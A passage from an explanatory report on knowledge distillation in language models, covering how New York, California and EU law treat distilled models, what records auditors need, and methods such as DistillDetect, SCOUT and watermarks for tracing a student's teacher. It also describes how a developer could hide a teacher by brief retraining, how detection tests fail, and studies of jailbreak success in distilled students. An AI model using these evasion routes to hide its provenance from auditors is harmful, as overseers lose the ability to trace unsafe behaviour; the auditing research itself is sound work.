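If the teacher is private, outsiders can test the student but cannot compare the two. If they find that the student complies with 20 per cent of harmful requests, they cannot check whether the teacher complies with 60 per cent or only 2. Knowing the teacher's rate would help them tell whether the student inherited the problem or lost a safeguard that the teacher had. The developer could measure that rate with a test it has already written.

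Public access to a teacher through a hosted service solves only part of this problem. The service may return text but no probabilities, and the owner can update or withdraw the model. If the developer used a fine-tuned internal version, as Google says it may have done for Gemma 4, the public version only approximates the actual teacher.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this private. New York's law on advanced AI, for example, lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A distillation recipe can be a trade secret, and naming an unreleased teacher might reveal a future product. Naming a teacher could also help attackers, because attacks that work on a teacher may work on its student, as the 2022 experiments with adversarial images suggested.

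These reasons for secrecy are much stronger for a teacher's weights and training data than for its name. They also apply mainly to publication, since a developer can give an auditor confidential access. A company may also keep its teacher secret to hide that it distilled a competitor's model without permission.

### Distilled models under New York and California law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered some distilled models. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), it defined a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or one distilled from such a model if the compute for distillation cost over $5 million. The law defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. Read literally, this definition would have excluded distillation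 from the specialist teachers that Xiaomi and DeepSeek used, because those teachers are the same size as their students.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment removed the distillation clause and copied California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Under both laws, a model doesn't count as a frontier model merely because its teacher was one.

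The legal threshold now depends on the student's own compute. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets it at 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. Cooley points out that a model can therefore cross the threshold during post-training.

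The text does not mention the compute used to train or run a teacher. A student trained from scratch is hard to describe as a modification of its teacher, so the teacher's training compute probably does not count towards the student's total. But if the developer made the student by pruning the teacher, the student could be a modification of the teacher, and the teacher's training compute might count. Two students of the same size could then have different legal status because one was pruned from its teacher and the other was trained from scratch.

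### A student below the threshold

Google trained the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion parameters, on 14 trillion tokens. Google hasn't named the model's teacher, so this example uses an invented one that has 500 billion parameters active per token and was trained on 40 trillion tokens. The calculations work the same way as those for Maverick and Behemoth.

| Compute | Calculation | Operations |
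|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 500 billion × 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Training the student | 6 × 27 billion × 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Running the teacher on the student's training text | 2 × 500 billion × 14 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |

The teacher exceeds the compute threshold in New York and California, but the student's own training used only about 1/44 of the threshold. Adding the compute used to run the teacher brings the total to 1.6 × 10²⁵, about a sixth of the threshold. The student could qualify as a frontier model only if the teacher's training also counted.

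The original New York law set a $5 million limit, and whether the student exceeded it would have depended on which costs counted. At the speed Meta reported for its GPUs and an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, training the student would cost about $3.2 million, which is under the limit, but running the teacher would add about $20 million.

### What the laws require for an unreleased teacher

Even if the Act had covered distilled models, the public would not necessarily have learned which teacher models were used, because the Act does not require any developer to name a teacher or describe the training data. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer in New York must publish its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

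A developer also doesn't have to publish this report for a teacher it never releases, because the duty applies only when it makes a model available to others. Large developers must still manage the risks of using frontier models internally and send summaries of their risk assessments to the state, by default every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. The state may therefore learn about risks from a private teacher that its student's auditors don't hear about.

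The original Act would also have required an annual independent audit, but the amendment dropped that requirement. The new office that administers the law can consider further reporting requirements, so it might be able to ask developers to identify teacher models without new legislation.

The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The AI Act's recitals count the compute used to generate synthetic data as part of a model's training compute. In the example above, the student's own training is below this lower threshold, but adding the compute used to run the teacher would put the total above it. It is less clear whether the teacher's compute counts when the teacher only assigns probabilities to existing text.

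If the teacher only wrote text for fine-tuning, the extra compute would hardly matter. Writing 800,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each would take the same teacher about 8 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.4 per cent of the compute used to train the student.

The EU has a separate rule for companies that build on someone else's model. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original did. For a student like one of DeepSeek's small R1 models, the threshold would be based on the compute used to train the Qwen or Llama model it started from, regardless of the teacher's size.

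### Records an auditor would need

A developer could provide most of the missing information without publishing it. New York's law makes this easier because giving a third party access to a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. A company could therefore let an auditor test an unreleased teacher without taking on the duties that come with a release.

| Record | Question it answers |
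|---|---|
| Name and exact version of every teacher, for each stage of training | Which models could have influenced the student? |
| The teachers' own teachers and main sources of training data | Could a trait or leaked test answers have come from further back? |
| Type of target, loss, order of the KL divergence and weight on the teacher | What signs of the teacher should the student show? |
| Amount of training data from each teacher, by subject | How much could the student have learned from each, and about what? |
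| Samples of that data before and after filtering | What did the filters remove, and what did they miss? |
| System prompts and hints given to the teachers | Did a behaviour come from an instruction instead of the teacher's weights? |
| Student checkpoints from before and after each distillation stage | When did the behaviour appear? |
| Access to the teachers or, for co-distillation, their checkpoints and a log of which data each one processed | Did the teacher have the behaviour when the student learned from it? |
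| Results of the same safety tests on teacher, student and control student | Did the student inherit the behaviour or lose a safeguard? |
| Compute used to train the student and to run the teachers | Does the student exceed a legal threshold? |

Many of these records exist by the end of an ordinary training run, so the developer mainly has to keep them. The control student, however, requires extra training. This may take only a few GPU-hours for a fine-tuned student, but it could mean repeating the whole pretraining run for a student distilled throughout pretraining. In that case, the developer could train a smaller control on part of the data, though the result would be less certain.

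## Tests by outsiders to find a model's teacher

An auditor who cannot get the developer's records can still compare the student with models that might have taught it. The two main methods are DistillDetect, which measures how the student's probabilities changed during training, and SCOUT, which compares the grammar of the student's answers with that of each candidate teacher's answers. Neither needs help from the teacher's owner, who may have other evidence such as watermarks and query logs.

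### How DistillDetect works

Rawat and colleagues designed DistillDetect for student models fine-tuned on text the teacher generated. The auditor needs a list of candidate teachers, about 200 prompts and a reference checkpoint. The auditor then takes these steps:

1. Have every candidate answer every prompt.
2. Run the student and the reference checkpoint over these answers, and record each model's average loss per token.
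3. Subtract the student's loss from the reference checkpoint's to get a score for each answer.
4. Average each candidate's scores. The candidate with the highest average is the most likely teacher.

The auditor needs probabilities from the student and the reference checkpoint, but only text from the candidates, so the list can include closed models.

An invented example shows why the reference checkpoint matters. Candidate A writes plain textbook prose that any model can predict easily, while candidate B, the real teacher, writes long, rambling reasoning.

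| Candidate | Loss under the reference | Loss under the student | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| B (the real teacher) | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The score measures how much training raises the probability the student gives to each candidate's text. The typical token probability rose from 0.30 to 0.45 for B's text, but only from 0.61 to 0.64 for A's. The student's loss alone would make A look like the teacher, because A's text was already more probable before training and remained so afterward.

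One candidate always ranks first, even if none of them taught the student. DistillDetect therefore also tests whether the top candidate's lead over the runner-up (0.35 in the example) exceeds a threshold by more than chance would explain. The threshold is calibrated on students with known teachers. It is above zero because, with 200 prompts, even a negligible lead can be statistically significant. The same candidate also has to pass on two different sets of prompts.

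### Results for students with known teachers

Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students from four small base models, using three teachers and two sets of maths prompts. They kept the 19 students that had improved and added a fourth candidate teacher that had taught none of them. DistillDetect identified the right teacher for all 19, both with maths test prompts and with programming ones. Choosing the teacher by the student's loss alone was right for only 2 of the 19, fewer than expected from guessing.

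In a separate run with each of the three teachers, the correct teacher already ranked first after the student had trained on 32 of that teacher's answers.

Seven publicly released students provided a more realistic test, since the researchers did not know exactly how their developers had trained them. Six were DeepSeek's small R1 models, and the seventh was s1.1-32B, which another group had trained on R1's answers. R1 ranked first among ten candidates for all seven students. When the researchers removed R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, R1 ranked first for none of them. Owners of closed models often hide the reasoning or show only a summary, so DistillDetect may well fail to identify these models as teachers.

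Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher was harder than ranking the candidates. DistillDetect confirmed the teacher for 13 of the 19 students. These were all 12 students of GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-8B, two teachers that write out their reasoning, and one of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B, which does not.

The researchers then removed the real teacher from the list to see whether the test would wrongly accept another candidate. It never did when other students of the same teacher had helped set the threshold. When the threshold came only from students of other teachers, the test accepted a wrong candidate in 5 of the 19 cases. An auditor who doesn't know the teacher may well have none of its other students to calibrate on, so the second error rate is more relevant.

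Unusual prompts also make a teacher harder to identify. When the researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B specialised instructions before collecting its answers, DistillDetect identified it as the teacher of only two of four students. Showing the candidate teachers a few of the student's answers as examples raised the number to three.

### The cases of QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also tested three models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. The evidence is strongest for Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Alibaba released a preview version in November 2024 and the final model in March 2025, and R1 came out in between. With the preview as the reference, R1 ranked first on both sets of prompts, well ahead of the next candidate teacher. Alibaba may have trained the final version on R1's answers, but the test cannot rule out that Alibaba's own reinforcement learning made QwQ's reasoning more like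 R1's.

For DeepSeek-R1, the reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an older and much smaller model. OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top of the candidate teachers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models had no suitable reference, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, from 2019. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest, but almost any modern reasoning model would resemble those two more than GPT-2 does. Rawat and colleagues call this result highly uncertain.

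They also looked for a trait specific to o1 and its successor o3, the unusually frequent use of characters outside the basic ASCII set, such as typographic symbols. The test replaces each of these characters in o1's answers with a code and measures how much this weakens the match with the student. In four students trained on o1's answers, the match weakened by 0.057 to 0.073. The largest change in models not expected to have learned from o1 was 0.037.

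The change was 0.94 for R1 and 0.83 for GPT-OSS-120B, more than ten times as large as in the known students. Something other than distillation probably contributes to such large values. The value for GPT-OSS-120B fell to 0.32 when the researchers used GPT-OSS-20B instead of GPT-2 XL as the reference, so part of the original value came from the choice of reference.

Even a reliable match would not show which model learned from the other, if either did. If R1 and GPT-OSS both learned from o1, they would resemble each other although neither taught the other. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer because it has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

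### Comparing patterns of grammar

Many released models return only text, which rules out DistillDetect. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) introduced a method that needs only text. It replaces each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and trains a classifier to recognise which sequences each candidate teacher tends to use. The classifier then assigns the student's answers to a candidate. With five candidates, its accuracy was well above the 20 per cent expected from guessing, but the paper says the practical value of this accuracy is unclear. The classifier has to choose one of the candidates even if none was the teacher.

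SCOUT, the method in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, uses the same kind of pattern but no classifier. It works as follows.

1. The student and all the candidates answer the same prompts. SCOUT tags the first 2,000 characters of each answer and counts every sequence of three, four or five tags.
2. Averaging a candidate's counts over all the prompts gives its profile. SCOUT then drops the 15 per cent of patterns that vary least between candidates.
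3. For each candidate, SCOUT measures the average distance between the student's answers and the profile.
4. It subtracts the average distance of the other candidates from the same profile, then divides by the spread of those distances.
5. The candidate with the lowest result is the most likely teacher. If its lead over the runner-up is below a threshold, SCOUT abstains.

Some of the patterns are easy to see in the text. Llama-3.3-70B puts numbered headings above its steps, Qwen3-8B keeps writing "let me", and GPT-OSS-120B leaves out articles and subjects.

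The fourth step does a job similar to that of DistillDetect's reference checkpoint. Suppose the student is at a distance of 0.40 from candidate A and 0.45 from candidate B, so A looks closer. But the other candidates are also close to A, at 0.42 on average with a spread of 0.05, and much further from B, at 0.60 with a spread of 0.10. The student's scores are then

A: (0.40 − 0.42) / 0.05 = −0.4

B: (0.45 − 0.60) / 0.10 = −1.5

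B is the better match because the student is unusually close to it. The comparison uses only current text, so the auditor does not need an earlier version of the student.

### Students that had further training

Developers often train a distilled model further. The SCOUT paper covers twelve models that various groups made from two of DeepSeek's small R1 models, mostly by reinforcement learning. Only two of the twelve were trained on more of R1's output. The table shows how many of the twelve each method traced to R1 when given ten candidate teachers.

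| Test prompts | SCOUT | Part-of-speech classifier | DistillDetect, original Qwen model as reference | DistillDetect, distilled R1 model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (OpenMathInstruct) | 12 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Maths (s1) | 12 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Conversation (OASST1) | 12 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Conversation (Dolly) | 12 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

With the right reference, DistillDetect matched SCOUT on maths, but it failed on conversation. The original Qwen models were specialised in maths, so learning to write like any assistant may have made every candidate's conversation more probable. That would hide R1's particular influence.

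In the last column, the auditor's reference model has already learned from the teacher. The score therefore measures only the later training, in which R1 mostly played no part. It is accurate for that training, but an auditor who did not know the reference's history could take it as evidence that R1 had never taught the student.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compare models' outputs to test whether one model derives from another through fine-tuning or similar changes. An auditor could use this test to identify the base model the student started from, but not the teacher whose answers it later learned from.

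SCOUT's perfect score covers a narrow set of cases. All twelve models descend from the same two parents and have the same teacher, which has a distinctive style of reasoning. The test also required SCOUT to choose a candidate, so the result doesn't show when it would abstain.

The researchers tested abstention on newly distilled students, with prompts in both maths and conversation. There were 19 students for each subject.

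| | SCOUT, maths | DistillDetect, maths | SCOUT, conversation | DistillDetect, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher on the list: correctly identified | 18 | 11 | 15 | 13 |
| Teacher removed: wrong model accepted | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Teacher removed, threshold set on other teachers: wrong model accepted | 0 | 10 | 0 | 12 |

SCOUT accepted no wrong candidate even with teachers it had not been calibrated on, which makes a positive result more trustworthy. But these tests included only four candidates, and a real auditor might have dozens.

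### Related candidates and several teachers

Both methods can only name a model on the auditor's list, and adding similar models to the list can change the answer. The SCOUT paper tested seven students of R1, adding the other six to the list for each one. SCOUT had picked R1 for all seven before the additions, but picked it for only one afterward. DistillDetect still picked R1 for six, because it could compare each student with the same model before distillation. SCOUT can therefore show that a student learned from R1 or something close to it, but may be unable to tell R1 from another model that R1 taught.

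*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) avoids this problem by identifying only the model family. Its method traced two students of GPT models to the GPT family, although one had started from Qwen3-8B and the other from Llama-3.1-8B. For models with undisclosed training, the paper reports only which family their text most resembles. This claim is weaker than saying the family taught them, and the evidence supports it better.

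Training a student on a second teacher can hide the first. The SCOUT researchers took 18 students that had each learned from one teacher and trained them further on 800 answers from another, making 36 combinations in total. After 40 answers, SCOUT picked the second teacher in 16 of the 36. After 200, it picked the second teacher in all of them. In a similar experiment, the researchers removed the second teacher from the list of candidates after training. SCOUT then identified the first teacher in 6 of 18 cases, the same rate as guessing among the three remaining candidates.

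A developer could hide a model's teacher by finishing with a short round of training on another model's answers. The extra training might make the student less capable. Students that switched to a weaker teacher lost 10.5 percentage points on one maths test and 13.6 on another, while those that switched to a stronger teacher improved.

A student that learns from several teachers can keep traces of more than one. Dream-7B moved closer to both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after training on data that included answers from both. But the researchers already knew the teachers and had the version of Dream-7B from before this training. An auditor using SCOUT normally would get one teacher's name or an abstention.

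### What an abstention means

An abstention means only that no candidate stands out in the student's current text. The real teacher might be missing from the candidate list or too similar to another candidate, or later training might have made its influence undetectable. The student might also have had no teacher.

The SCOUT paper proves a limit that applies to any method based on text alone. Suppose a student has one of two equally likely training histories, one with a certain teacher and one without. The total variation distance, TV, measures how different the student's answers would be under the two histories, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. The best possible accuracy in telling them apart is

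(1 + TV) / 2

If TV is 0.2, no test can be right more than 60 per cent of the time. If later training has made the answers identical, the auditor can do no better than chance. More prompts can give small differences more chances to show up, but they don't help if no differences remain.

### Students that learned from probabilities

Both methods assume that the student learned from text the teacher wrote. A student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities, either on an existing corpus or on its own answers, and neither paper tests this. The mathematics of DistillDetect gives some idea of what to expect. Averaged over enough of the teacher's text, the teacher's score is approximately

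KL(teacher ‖ reference) − KL(teacher ‖ student)

so it measures how much closer to the teacher the student has come in forward KL. Training with soft targets reduces the same kind of divergence, though on different text, so DistillDetect could work there if the auditor had a suitable reference. The signal might be faint. Lu and Liu found that students of their largest teacher agreed with it no more than with an identical student that had no teacher.

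On-policy distillation usually minimises reverse KL, which can make DistillDetect's score misleading. In the earlier breakfast example, student A spread its probability evenly over "tea", "coffee" and "gravel", while student B almost always wrote "tea". Suppose training turned student A into student B. The reverse KL would fall from 0.68 to 0.58, so the student would be closer to its teacher by the measure used in training. But the forward KL would rise from 0.32 to 1.24, giving the real teacher a score of 0.32 − 1.24 = −0.92, which would wrongly suggest that the student had moved away from it.

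The effect may be smaller in practice, because a large language model can match its teacher more closely than this three-word example allows, and developers often fine-tune on teacher-written text first. SCOUT might do better because it analyses the student's text, where any habit adopted from the teacher should appear. Nobody has published a test of either prediction on a large model.

### Could either test recognise Behemoth's student?

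Most of these difficulties apply to Llama 4 Maverick. Meta has not released its teacher, Behemoth, so an auditor cannot collect Behemoth's answers and add the model to the list of candidate teachers. Neither DistillDetect nor SCOUT could identify it. The best possible result is an abstention, which would look the same as the result for a model with no teacher.

The auditor could try another Meta model as a stand-in for Behemoth. SCOUT's confusion between R1 and its students suggests that a close relative might match. But Meta's models also share training data and post-training methods, so a match would be likely whether or not Behemoth had taught Maverick.

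Even if Meta gave an auditor private access to Behemoth, DistillDetect would still need a version of Maverick from before co-distillation, and neither public version qualifies. SCOUT doesn't need one, but it might still fail to identify Behemoth as the teacher, because Behemoth supplied probabilities on existing text and Meta later fine-tuned Maverick on other material. In the switching experiment, 200 answers from a new teacher were enough to change the result.

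*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only the student's weights and query access to the suspected teacher. The method creates its own inputs and compares the two models' responses, so it could work without an earlier version of Maverick. But Shi and colleagues tested it on image models, and the auditor would still need access to Behemoth.

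### Tracing individual sentences

Even if an auditor identifies the teacher, a particular behaviour could have come from the base model or from later training. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) try to trace each sentence the student writes to its source. They run the teacher, the base model and the distilled student over the same answer and calculate the typical probability each gives to the tokens in each sentence. They then compare the three numbers to place the sentence in one of four groups, as in these invented examples.

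| Teacher | Base model | Distilled student | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | Shared: all three models find it about equally likely |
| 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.85 | Teacher: much more likely under the teacher than the base model |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 | Base model: much more likely under the base model than the teacher |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.80 | Boosted: similar in teacher and base model, but different after distillation |

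Liu and colleagues applied this to three released reasoning models, two of them distilled from versions of R1. On maths and science questions, teacher and boosted sentences together made up over 70 per cent of the output on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start of an answer, where the model analyses the question and plans its approach. In the two models distilled from R1, teacher sentences were also more common in correct answers than in wrong ones.

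One of these models, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, is an unusually clear case. After about 4,000 tokens, its answers quickly shifted to teacher sentences. Its base model could only handle about 4,000 tokens effectively, so the student's ability to continue past that point seems unlikely to have come from the base model.

The labels are less certain elsewhere. For each model and test, the researchers chose the cut-off, between 0.05 and 0.2, that separated the groups most cleanly. The size of each group therefore depends partly on this choice, but the differences between correct and incorrect answers remained with other cut-offs.

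The method also gives some evidence about which model was the teacher. When Liu and colleagues analysed a student of R1 as though GPT-OSS-120B had taught it, few sentences fell into the teacher group. They also tried to separate what the third model, LIMO-v2, learned from each of its teachers, R1 and QwQ-32B. R1 seemed to help more on science and QwQ slightly more on maths. But if QwQ had learned from R1, as Rawat and colleagues suspect, some of QwQ's apparent contribution could have come from R1.

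An auditor could in principle use the same comparison to see which sentences in a harmful answer the teacher would probably have written. However, Liu and colleagues tested the method only on maths and science, and it requires probabilities from the teacher, so it cannot be used when the teacher is unreleased.

### Unsafe answers that resemble the base model

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, looked for the source of unsafe answers. In deliberative alignment, a teacher receives written safety rules and reasons about how they apply to a request before answering. The student then trains on the reasoning and the answer without seeing the rules. Pathmanathan and Huang paired seven teachers with six students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student.

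For many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer from a student, more than half of eight new attempts were safe. The researchers found that the student's probabilities were usually closer to the base model's when the answer was unsafe. The difference was clearer in the two models' activations at the last token. They concluded that the unsafe behaviour came from the base model and had survived distillation.

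They used this finding to make the students safer. For each prompt, the student wrote eight answers, and the researchers kept the one whose activations were least like the base model's. This cut the success rate of three sets of jailbreaks by 28 to 35 per cent, while picking an answer at random made almost no difference. After reinforcement learning, the reduction was 22 to 48 per cent. Before reinforcement learning, the method also lowered scores by about 8 per cent in maths and 11 per cent in general knowledge.

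Similarity to the base model helps predict which answers are unsafe, but this does not show that the base model caused them. Deliberative alignment teaches the student to write a particular kind of safety reasoning before it refuses. Safe answers would contain more of this reasoning and so look less like the base model's answers, even if the base model did not cause the unsafe ones.

Two of the study's other results are consistent with this explanation. The selection method hardly worked on models with ordinary instruction tuning, where it changed attack success by at most 2.3 per cent. Pathmanathan and Huang take this to mean that the problem is specific to training on reasoning, but it could also mean that ordinary tuning does not make safe answers as distinctive. When they selected answers by KL divergence instead of activations, attacks from two of the three sets of jailbreaks became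 more successful after reinforcement learning. If unsafe answers simply came from the base model's probabilities, the KL measure should have remained useful.

### Testing for cause with a control student

Two models can share a behaviour because one taught the other, because both learned from a third, or because their developers used the same public data. For example, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, so a model can learn from another's outputs without deliberate distillation. DistillDetect and SCOUT test for a general resemblance, so an auditor cannot use them to identify which particular behaviours came from the teacher. A student's style of reasoning can come from R1 while its unsafe answers come from its base model.

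Suppose a student model complies with harmful requests. Comparing it with a control student, taught by a similar teacher that doesn't comply, can test whether the first student's teacher caused the behaviour. If both students go through every training stage, the comparison can also separate the teacher's effect from that of later training.

| | Student | Control student |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 6% |
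| After distillation | 22% | 10% |
| After later reinforcement learning | 30% | 11% |

Both students started at 6 per cent. Distilling the control student from a teacher without the behaviour added 4 points, so this much of the rise would probably have happened anyway. Distillation from the real teacher added 12 points more than that. Reinforcement learning then added 8 points to the real teacher's student but only 1 to the control, so it mostly amplified something the student had learned from its teacher. An auditor who compared only that student's checkpoints would have attributed all 8 points to reinforcement learning.

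The auditor would need several students and several controls to tell a difference of 12 points from chance, because students trained in the same way can differ widely, as the agents that learned to delete things did.

If the developer will not help, an auditor can run a weaker version of this test with a public base model and a teacher identified by DistillDetect or SCOUT. The auditor trains new students on that teacher's answers, along with controls, and checks whether the behaviour appears in the students but not in the controls. If it does, the teacher could have caused the behaviour in the released model. If it does not, that is some evidence against this explanation, but the developer may have used other prompts, more data or a different version of the teacher.

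## Evidence held by the teacher's owner

The owner of a closed model has evidence that an outside auditor lacks. The owner can hide a mark in the model's output text, then look for traces of it in a suspected student. The owner also has records of who queried the model and what they asked. Both kinds of evidence are most useful for detecting distillation through text.

### How a watermark reaches the student

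A statistical watermark is a slight, secret preference for some tokens over others. In a common design, the owner's software combines the last few tokens with a secret key and uses the result to choose a random part of the vocabulary, often half, as the "green list" for the next token. It adds a fixed amount to the logit of every green token before the model picks the next token. The list changes with the preceding tokens, so the watermark doesn't favour the same words everywhere.

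In the tea example, suppose "mug" is green after "into the" and the other two words are not. Adding 1 to the logit of "mug" raises its probability from 0.12 to 0.27 and lowers that of "cup" from 0.87 to 0.72. In the teacher's text, "mug" then follows those words more than twice as often as it otherwise would, and a student trained on that text learns the inflated rate. Unlike the preference for owls, this bias is in the words themselves, so a student can learn it without sharing the teacher's starting weights.

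To test a student, the owner gives it many different contexts, uses the key to work out the green list for each, and measures how much probability the student gives to green tokens. If the student returns only text, the owner can sample one token per context and count the green ones. A model that never learned from the marked text should choose green tokens at the base rate γ, the share of the vocabulary on the list. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) show that if the green share over n contexts is g, the chance of an unconnected model scoring that high is at most

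p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

With half the vocabulary on the list, the formula gives these values:

| Contexts tested | Green share | p |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 55% | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0.82 |
| 25,000 | 51% | 0.007 |

An excess of five percentage points is weak evidence in 200 contexts but strong evidence in 1,000. With enough queries, the owner can detect even a very faint mark.

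### Making the mark easier to learn

A stronger mark is easier to find in the student, but it also makes the teacher's answers worse. Xu and colleagues looked for a way to get more detection for the same damage. Their method runs a small proxy model beside the teacher as a stand-in for the unknown student. If the proxy gives a token the probability q, and gives all the green tokens together the probability L, the teacher's logit for that token changes in proportion to

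q × (1 − L) if the token is green, and −q × L if it is not

The method therefore concentrates its boosts on tokens that a student is likely to write anyway. If the proxy has the tea probabilities, the boost for "mug" when it is the only green word is more than six times the boost for "sink" when "sink" is the only green word. An ordinary green list boosts both equally, even though "sink" spoils the sentence.

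The most realistic test used a Qwen proxy and a Llama student that the owner could only sample from. Xu and colleagues trained 100 students on marked answers to school maths problems and 100 on unmarked answers. Their method detected 55 per cent of the marked students without flagging any unmarked ones, while an ordinary green list detected 24 per cent. Even with no false positives among 100 unmarked students, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, which would be too high for an owner who screens many models.

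The mark also reduced the share of problems the teacher solved to 67 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent under a weaker version. Few companies would accept that loss when serving ordinary customers, and Xu and colleagues expect owners to mark only the traffic they suspect. A student may then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, which makes the mark harder to detect.

### A watermark inside the weights

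These marks depend on the owner's software choosing the tokens, so they disappear if someone steals the weights and runs the model without that software. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) put the mark in the weights of mixture-of-experts models. They secretly chose three experts, the sub-networks that such a model switches between, and trained them to favour a fixed green list containing a quarter of the vocabulary.

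To check a text, the owner runs it through its own copy of the model, finds the positions that used those experts, and counts how many of the next tokens are green. The test compares this count, H, with what the unmarked model would have produced:

Z = (H − Σμ) / √(Σ μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the probability that the unmarked model gives to green tokens at each position. If μ is 0.25 at each of 100 positions, the expected count is 25, and a count of 38 gives a Z of 3.

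Across eight models, the test detected 92.5 per cent of marked texts about 300 tokens long, at a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts. The mark lowered average benchmark accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, although coding scores fell by 1.8. It raised the perplexity of the models' text, measured with another model, by 14 per cent.

The mark also survived distillation into a model without experts. Te Lintelo and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama students, each on 40,000 passages from a different marked teacher. The test flagged 79.2 per cent of one student's texts and 81.1 per cent of the other's, compared with 1.4 and 1.3 per cent for control students trained on the same teachers without the mark.

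The control rates are slightly above the intended 1 per cent. The excess is small enough to be chance, but it matters for an accusation because the researchers set the threshold using human text and text from three sorts of unmarked model, none of them a distilled student. An accused developer may well have distilled its model legitimately from another teacher, and the 1 per cent rate doesn't cover that case. Te Lintelo and colleagues recommend including control students when setting the threshold.

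These rates also apply to individual texts, so one flagged text is weak evidence against a model. The evidence is much stronger if the test flags most of a model's texts, but the texts are not independent of each other. A model that was not trained on the teacher's output may still happen to favour the green list, and it will then do so across its texts.

### Finding the mark from text alone

Counting favoured tokens works poorly when the owner has only the student's text, because the count is informative only where the student repeats contexts from the teacher's marked text. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta instead use a test called WM-Basin, which measures what another model would learn from a text.

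1. The owner collects answers from the suspect, and answers from the teacher marked with the real key and with each of 999 decoy keys.
2. For each set of answers, the owner computes the average gradient that would make a small unmarked model more likely to write them.
3. The owner removes the directions that are common in the gradients from 43 unmarked models, since these reflect the subject and format of the answers.
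4. The owner ranks all 1,000 keys by how closely their remaining gradients point in the same direction as the suspect's.

The p-value is the real key's rank divided by 1,000. If the suspect model was never trained on text marked with that key, the key is equally likely to have any rank.

Chang and colleagues used distillation to train 1,200 student models on maths, starting from 24 different models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the WM-Basin test detected 79 per cent of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token, and 45 per cent when it depended on three. The older token-counting test detected 29 per cent and 1.3 per cent in the same two cases. This watermark preserves the teacher's overall probabilities, and students trained on watermarked answers did as well at maths as one trained on unmarked answers. Preparing the keys took about 450 GPU-hours, and testing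 each suspect model then took about 1.6 GPU-hours.

A model can test negative even if it was trained on the teacher's answers. Detection was no better than chance when a tenth or fewer of the training answers carried the mark. The test also mostly failed when the researchers asked the same students for code or conversation instead of maths. Rewriting the teacher's text or giving the student more training generally weakens such marks.

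A positive result can also mislead, because the p-value is valid on average over randomly drawn keys, while an owner may use a single key for all its traffic. At a nominal error rate of 5 per cent, the median key wrongly flagged 4.3 per cent of samples from unmarked models, while the worst of the 1,000 keys flagged between 23 and 26 per cent. Some of that spread is chance, since the worst of 1,000 perfectly calibrated keys could reach about 13.5 per cent in a test of this size. Before accusing anyone, an owner should test its own key on models that could not have learned from the marked text.

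According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks text generated by Claude models released since August 2026. Student models trained on text from earlier Claude models would not carry that watermark, so it cannot show whether the accusations Anthropic made in February and June are true.

### Using logged queries as the test set

An owner without a watermark may still have the prompts that a suspected developer sent. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) propose using those prompts as the test set. If the developer trained on the teacher's answers to them, the student should predict the answers unusually well.

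To find out what "unusually" means, the auditor trains two groups of comparison models, called shadow models. One group learns from the teacher's reasoning on the logged questions and the other from reference answers to the same questions. The auditor measures how well every model predicts the teacher's reasoning on each question. For each question, the auditor then calculates how much better the suspect's result fits the first group than the second, as a log-likelihood ratio, and adds up the ratios. If there are M shadow models in each group, the p-value is

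p = (1 + number of independent shadows scoring at least as high as the suspect) / (M + 1)

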